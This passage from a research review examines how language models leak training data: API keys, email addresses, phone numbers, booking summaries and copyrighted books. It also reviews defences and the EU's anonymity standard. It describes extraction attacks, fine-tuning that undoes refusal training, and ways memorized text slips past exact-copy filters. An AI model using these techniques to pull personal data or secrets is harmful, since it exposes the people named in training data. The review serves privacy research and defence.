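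Querying the models and taking their most likely answer recovered an average of 28 to 44 of each provider's 100 keys, depending on the model. A more elaborate method, which also relied only on the models' replies, raised this to between 35 and 49. Results varied widely between providers. Across the three models, the second method recovered 56 to 65 of the Google keys but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys.

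Most of the plausible keys were still fake. In the most favourable tests, about 24% of the candidate Google keys were real, but only about 2.4% of the candidate OpenAI keys were, or about 40 fakes for every real one. An attacker could try each key on the provider's service, which is easier than checking whether a phone number belongs to a particular person, though the provider might notice the failed attempts.

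These rates are weak evidence about commercial models. The fine-tuning sets had only 100 snippets for each provider, and the prompts closely resembled the training text. A smaller share of the candidate Google and DeepSeek keys was real when the prompts differed more from that text.

Zhao and colleagues separately tried three deployed systems, which they name as Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They show six keys that these systems produced, five for DeepSeek's service and one for Google's, and found all six on GitHub. They didn't try to use the keys, for ethical reasons, so some or all may no longer work. The six are representative examples, and they report no overall success rate.

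Six exact matches are good evidence that deployed systems can output real keys, since chance can't explain them. They don't show how often this happens or how many people it affects. Because all six were already on GitHub, the test provides no evidence about keys from private code.

### Models trained on private records

Companies also fine-tune models on records that were never on the web, such as customer conversations or patient notes. A leak from such a model could reveal information that a search engine can't find. Researchers can rarely publish tests on real private records, so most of the evidence comes from public datasets that stand in for them.

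Carlini and colleagues recovered a social security number and two credit card numbers from models trained on the Enron emails, which were private until a US regulator released them. Before training, they had removed quoted text from replies and left out company-wide emails, so repeated copies in reply chains don't explain the result.

Later work has recovered many more contact details from such emails. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, mainly study an attack that requires access to the model's weights. For comparison, they also sampled from models trained on the Enron emails without altering the models' internals. This produced 2,428 distinct training addresses from GPT-Neo, 4,841 from Phi-2B and 7,944 from Llama 3 8B, along with 1,957 to 3,330 phone numbers. Some of the addresses may again be guesses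 based on Enron's naming pattern, but the phone numbers are harder to explain that way.

In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 customer dialogues from MultiWOZ, a public research dataset about booking restaurants, hotels and trains. A booking bot keeps a running summary of what the customer wants, such as an Italian restaurant in the centre for three people at seven o'clock. Training teaches the model to write these summaries but not the customer's own words, so Zhang and colleagues tried to extract the summaries.

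In this study, the attacker could see token probabilities. The attacker first drew 10,000 samples without any information about customers. Of the distinct summaries produced, 336 (about 14%) matched the training data. When the attacker ranked the outputs with a membership score and kept the top 100, up to 42% of the summaries and 76% of the individual details were correct. When the attacker instead started from part of a real training summary, the best results were over 70% for whole summaries and 100% for individual details.

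These figures probably overstate how much the model had memorized. Zhang and colleagues counted a summary as correct if it matched all or part of any summary in the training data. One example is a train booking on a Friday for two people, which almost any bot trained on travel bookings could produce by chance. The study didn't check how often the summaries matched bookings left out of the training data, which would show how many matches come from guessing. The prompts that began with part of a real summary also require an attacker to have already seen some of the customer's record, perhaps in a leaked log.

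The study identifies a cause of memorization that the developer controls. The bot trains on each turn of a conversation separately, and each turn's summary repeats what the customer has said so far. A request made at the start of a ten-turn conversation can therefore occur ten times in the training data. Longer summaries have fewer copies because they build up later in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the model was worse at completing a summary when it was given more of it to start with.

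Evidence on patient notes is thinner. Huang and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lehman and colleagues, who trained the language model BERT on clinical notes and tried to recover patients' names together with their conditions. They couldn't meaningfully connect the two with the methods they used. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot fine-tuned on notes like Marta Ilvane's, because BERT fills in missing words instead of writing continuous text and is much smaller than the models a hospital might use today. The experiments with planted secrets are a better guide to that risk. In several of them, researchers could extract details from small models when the training data contained no more than 16 copies.

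### Is it a harm to repeat public details?

Most of the real contact details that researchers have extracted from web-trained models were already public. Huang and colleagues argue that leaking such details adds little risk. In their tests, the model got many email addresses right when it was given the organization's domain, but an attacker could have guessed most of those from the naming pattern. Without the domain, the largest model got no more than about 1% right unless it was given the text that came before the address in the training data. An attacker who has found that text on the web can read the address right after it and doesn't need the model. If the training data is private, the attacker can't get the text.

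This argument holds well for someone looking for a particular person, because a search engine finds a published address far more reliably than a model that gets a few per cent of addresses right from a name. It holds less well for someone collecting any addresses they can get, since prompts with empty headers and no real training text produced hundreds of them. Even so, a spammer could gather more public addresses by searching the web, and wouldn't have to separate real addresses from invented ones.

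The opposing argument is that people share details for a purpose, and a model can put them to another use. For example, GPT-2 repeated contact details from a software project. Huang and colleagues also accept that people may share information without expecting it to spread. Lukas and colleagues add that a detail isn't public just because many people have it. Someone's home address may appear in many emails between colleagues and still be private. Extra copies make a detail easier to extract, but their number is a poor test of whether its owner minds.

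The two sides are partly addressing different questions. In their first argument, Huang and colleagues compare an attacker who has the model with one who has only a search engine, and by that comparison the harm from public data is usually small. The second argument is about the person whose data it is, who may be harmed even if there is no attacker. Fernando, the Spanish engineer, received calls and messages from people who only wanted to reach a shop or a restaurant. It made no difference to him whether his number had been public or whether the chatbot had memorized, looked up or invented it.

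The comparison with a search engine also weakens once information is taken down. If a website removes Odile Farrant's phone number at her request, search engines will eventually stop showing it, but a model trained on the old page may still produce it. A company can cancel an exposed API key within minutes, so a model that repeats it afterward does no further damage, but Odile would have to change her number and tell everyone who uses it.

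## Trials of measures meant to prevent extraction

To prevent extraction, developers can clean the training data, limit how much a model learns from any one record, or control what the finished model outputs. Researchers have tested most of these measures, usually on models much smaller than commercial ones.

### Removing repeated text

Models memorize repeated text most readily, so deleting the extra copies is an obvious first step. Developers of web datasets often delete duplicate pages, but this leaves quotations, adverts and other passages that many different pages share. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found millions of passages with ten or more copies in each of two such datasets. On average, models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one.

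A test of deduplication compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models that Katherine Lee and colleagues had trained, one on C4 and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from its training data, about 21 times as many as the second, which produced 68,090. Lee and colleagues report in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that models trained on deduplicated data predict text as well as models trained on the original data, and sometimes better.

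Deduplication doesn't always work this well. In Nasr and colleagues' audit of open models, the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data output slightly more distinct training strings than the standard ones. Pythia's developers had removed duplicate documents but not repeated passages, which may explain why deduplication didn't help. The benefit may also be smaller for fine-tuned models. Lukas and colleagues found that personal details appearing twice as often in the fine-tuning data leaked only about twice as often.

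Exact deduplication leaves near-copies in place, and a model can still memorize a passage that occurs once. When the model trained on deduplicated C4 reproduced training text, an attacker who could see token probabilities could recognize that text almost as well as with the ordinary model. The best membership score had an AUC of 0.87 for the model trained on deduplicated data and 0.88 for the ordinary model.

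Deduplication with a 50-token threshold also works better for long passages than for contact details. Odile Farrant's signature is about 20 tokens long, so if the emails that contain it differ in every other respect, deduplication would leave every copy of the signature in the data.

### Removing personal details

Scrubbing means removing personal details from text before training. A program called a tagger marks names, places and similar details, and another step replaces each with a blank. Some developers use a consistent pseudonym instead, which keeps more of the meaning but lets an attacker link several facts about the same person.

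Lukas and colleagues compared scrubbing with differentially private training ($\varepsilon = 8$). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on European human rights cases and ran the three attacks they had defined. For the extraction attack, they sent 15,000 empty prompts and collected about four million tokens.

| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
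| Personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blanked-out details reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answer picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 9 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Both defences noticeably raised the model's perplexity. Much of the increase from scrubbing probably comes from losing the details themselves, because masking them in the undefended model's output raised its perplexity to 14.

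The zeros for scrubbing may undercount leaks. Lukas and colleagues used taggers to find personal details both when scrubbing and when measuring leaks, so a kind of detail that taggers miss could survive the scrubbing and go uncounted. They cite taggers that found 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers in clinical text. If hospital notes contained a million names, a tagger that found 97% of them would leave 30,000 in the training data. Taggers also miss descriptions that identify someone indirectly. A scrubbed version of Marta Ilvane's note might still mention a broken wrist and hepatitis C, so a colleague who knew about her wrist could recognize her.

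Differential privacy protected some personal details better than others. When Lukas and colleagues used it to fine-tune models on the Enron emails, they found no leaks of real phone numbers, but some email addresses still leaked, probably because they resemble their owners' names. Across their datasets, they never saw a model trained this way leak a detail that occurred only once in the training data. On reviews of healthcare facilities, however, differential privacy reduced the share of details extracted by only about half, from 13.6% to 6.5%.

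### VaultGemma and noise in training

Google applied differential privacy to a model's whole initial training, not just its fine-tuning. VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as an ordinary Google model, Gemma 2 27B. For each training sequence $i$, the software computes a gradient $g_i$, which gives the change in the weights that would most quickly improve the model's prediction of that sequence. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, adds up the gradients of a batch of $B$ sequences, and adds random noise:

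$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

Sinha, McKenna and colleagues report using batches of about 518,000 sequences and adding noise with a standard deviation of about $0.61\,C$ in any direction, where $C$ is the most that one sequence can contribute to an update. One sequence can therefore shift the weights by at most 1.6 times the typical noise, which makes its effect hard to detect. If 1,000 sequences in a batch share a pattern, their combined shift can be 1,600 times the typical noise, so the model can still learn what many sequences have in common.

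The guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ covers one 1,024-token sequence, which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Google's sampling could also put the same document into the training mix up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. For text with seven copies, the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 14$, which allows the odds of a leak to rise by a factor of about 1.2 million instead of 7.4.

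Sinha, McKenna and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorization with about a million samples from its training data. Given 50 tokens, the model never reproduced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of them changed. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with showed some memorization. If the samples were random, the true rate for VaultGemma is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Even that low rate would allow for up to about 38,000 memorized sequences among the roughly 13 billion in the training data.

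The model paid for this with a large loss of ability.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, ordinary training | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The relative loss is greatest on general knowledge. This fits the theory that accuracy on rare cases requires memorization, since a trivia answer may appear in only a few training documents.

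### A re-test on repeated passages

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages from a public benchmark, chosen to be difficult for it. The paper describes each passage as occurring at least five times in the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly for 7.6% of the passages, or about 1,100. The rate was 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on similar data without differential privacy.

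Both results can be correct because the two tests sampled different text. Most passages in a random sample probably have few copies, and the guarantee protects those well. For a passage with five copies, the guarantee has already weakened to $\varepsilon = 10$. Text that occurs five times in the Pile may also occur far more often in Google's much larger dataset. The benchmark also favours passages that a model can reproduce from some prompt, so 7.6% isn't the rate for repeated text in general.

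A serious weakness of the re-test is that Google hasn't published VaultGemma's training data. Diwan and colleagues know that the passages are in the Pile, but not whether VaultGemma trained on them or how many times. Some of the 1,100 may be predictable text that the model could complete without having memorized it. They didn't measure how often it completes similar passages that it can't have trained on, which would have shown how much this matters. But one of their examples is hard to explain without memorization. VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and the chance of guessing 20 such characters is about one in $10^{24}$.

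The comparison with Gemma 2 2B suggests that private training cut memorization of these passages by about 30%. But Gemma 2 2B has more than twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more, so some of the difference may come from size.

Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 queries asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two replies (1%) matched real people, which the team says isn't calibrated evidence of memorization. The evidence is weaker than the 1% rate suggests, because the six templates and ten names allow only 60 different prompts. With greedy decoding, a model gives the same reply to the same prompt each time, so the two matches could be one reply counted twice.

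### Refusal training and what fine-tuning brings back

Training a chatbot to answer as an assistant and to decline some requests greatly reduces copying in ordinary use. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested GPT-4o on passages from 81 copyrighted books, and no output repeated more than 26 consecutive words of the original. This measure adds little expense because commercial chatbots need such training anyway.

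But this training leaves the memorized text in the weights. The developer of Llama 3.1 405B has published versions from before and after the training. The earlier version reproduced large amounts of the books, and the later version almost none. Later fine-tuning, even on other authors' books, can make a model reproduce memorized text again.

Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), who co-wrote several of the memorization studies described earlier, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this figure isn't valid evidence. It counts any match of five or more words across 100 outputs per excerpt, so the models had written about 100 times the length of each book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, from which a good writer could reconstruct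 some of the original phrases.

A control experiment supports this criticism. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on synthetic stories, it reproduced almost no long passages of *The Handmaid's Tale* but still scored 19.4% on the coverage measure. Cooper found that reported coverage was 20% to 51% in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

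Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text. Liu and colleagues broke down the results of tests on authors who weren't in the fine-tuning data. Coverage averaged 48.5%, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of 50 words or more, which is roughly 2.7% of a book on average. A few books were far above that average, including *Coraline*, where GPT-4o's long matches covered 68.9% of the text.

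Liu and colleagues also report two controls using unrelated books, both of which put the level expected by chance well below their results. Cooper asks for a different control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended.

### Filters that block exact copies

An operator can also check a model's output against its training data. The simplest filter discards any reply that contains a long copied string and has the model try again. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that works during generation. Before the model outputs a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token string from the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another.

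Searching hundreds of gigabytes at every step would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the index took up 1.6 gigabytes when it covered only repeated strings and 40.5 gigabytes when it covered every string. The researchers found no loss of performance on other tasks.

A filter that checks a model's output against an index of training text can stop every exact copy of an indexed string, but it doesn't stop near-copies. In tests on four GPT-Neo models, such a filter made outputs much less similar to the training text, but some remained very close to it. After the filter blocked a token, a model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then continue the memorized passage. GitHub's Copilot had a filter for code that matched public code over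 a span of about 150 characters, but memorized code could get past it with slight changes in format or wording, sometimes without the user asking for them.

Such a filter may do little for personal details. If it blocks the word "Desk" while a model is writing Odile Farrant's signature, the model might write "Claims Dept" instead and then give her number correctly. A number shorter than ten tokens would also pass if different words came before it. An index that contains only repeated strings doesn't protect someone whose details occur once. A user who sees a block can also infer that the blocked text is probably in the training data.

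### Hidden probabilities and limits on queries

Many attacks use token probabilities to identify memorized text, so a company can make them harder by returning only text. Kandpal and colleagues didn't test this measure, but their figures can be used to estimate what the attacker would lose. About one in 1,000 of the 100-character strings their model generated came from its training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 strings that weren't in the training data, their best score identified about 60% of heavily repeated training strings and 10% of those that occurred once. About 38% of the flagged strings would therefore come from the training data if all the copied strings were heavily repeated, and about 9% if all of them occurred only once, compared with 0.1% of strings picked at random.

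Hiding a model's output probabilities makes memorized text harder to recognize but doesn't stop the model from producing it. Researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT and whole books from other commercial models using only the returned text. An attacker can also use a search engine to check whether output was copied from a public web page, but this doesn't work for private text such as a hospital note.

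A limit on queries is best at protecting text that the model rarely produces. If a phone number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing per attempt, an attacker limited to 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of extracting it. If the chance per attempt is 5%, the attacker's chance rises to 99.4% under the same limit. Limits also inconvenience researchers and heavy users, and an attacker may get around them by using several accounts.

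The trials give only indirect evidence about how well limits on querying work. Diwan and colleagues found that allowing five attempts per passage instead of one raised VaultGemma's rate of exact matches from 7.6% to 9.8%, so one attempt recovered more than three quarters of what five did. In Lukas and colleagues' test on undefended GPT-2 Large, the attacker found more personal details as the number of tokens grew from 500,000 to 4 million, but the share that were real fell from 50% to 30%. At the 2023 prices they quote, four million tokens would have cost between $1.60 and $240, so price alone is a weak limit.

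### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain records. The surest way is to delete the records and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. The developer then has to show that the text is gone, because further training can leave text in the model and only make it harder to extract, as chat training did in Llama 3.1 405B.

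Two experiments from 2025 show that even full retraining does not always prevent extraction. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a retrained model could still complete many deleted passages, largely because similar text remained in the training data. Borkar and colleagues found that deleting some people's email addresses exposed other people's. A method that exactly reproduced the results of retraining with less computation would have the same problems. If Odile Farrant asked for her signature to be deleted, the developer would have to find every variant of it before retraining, then test the new model for other people's details.

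### The European standard for an anonymous model

Whether a model retains personal data has legal consequences in the European Union, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous information. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set a standard for models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and an "insignificant" likelihood that someone would obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

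Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, along with the cost and time involved. They may demand less testing of an internal tool for employees than of a public model. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so regulators decide case by case. According to the opinion, passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

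In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which says that the same data may be anonymous for one organization but not for another. The draft follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, and the final version would replace a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Opinion 28/2024 tells regulators to apply the 2014 opinion to models, so replacing it could affect how regulators assess them. For example, a developer who holds the training data can recognize a leaked record more easily than a customer who can only send prompts. The consultation on the draft was due to run until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

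A second draft from the same day, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests ways to reduce the personal data in training sets. Developers could leave out certain websites, filter out text in recognizable formats, or replace real data with synthetic data. A format filter would probably catch a phone number but miss Marta's diagnosis.

None of the trials above would meet the standard in Opinion 28/2024. Refusals, output filters and query limits can lower the likelihood of obtaining data through queries, but they don't protect against someone who has the weights. This limitation matters most for models with public weights, such as VaultGemma. Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of about 21, but the model still reproduced tens of thousands of training strings, and Kandpal and colleagues didn't check how many contained personal data.

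Combining scrubbing with differential privacy comes closest to preventing extraction. When Lukas and colleagues tested a model trained with both, every attack either did no better than chance or recovered nothing. But the result covers one small model and only its fine-tuning data, and the scrubbing depends on taggers that miss some personal details.

VaultGemma's guarantee is useful because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried, which the opinion says passing a test can't do. It strongly protects a random password or phone number that occurs in a single sequence. The test on a million samples adds less, because the standard applies to every person and a random sample can easily miss the few whose details occur most often. The re-test targeted repeated text, but it would count against VaultGemma under this standard only if the reproduced passages contained personal data from its training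 set. To support a claim of anonymity, a developer would need to search the training data for people like Odile Farrant, whose details recur hundreds of times, and test whether the model reveals those details.
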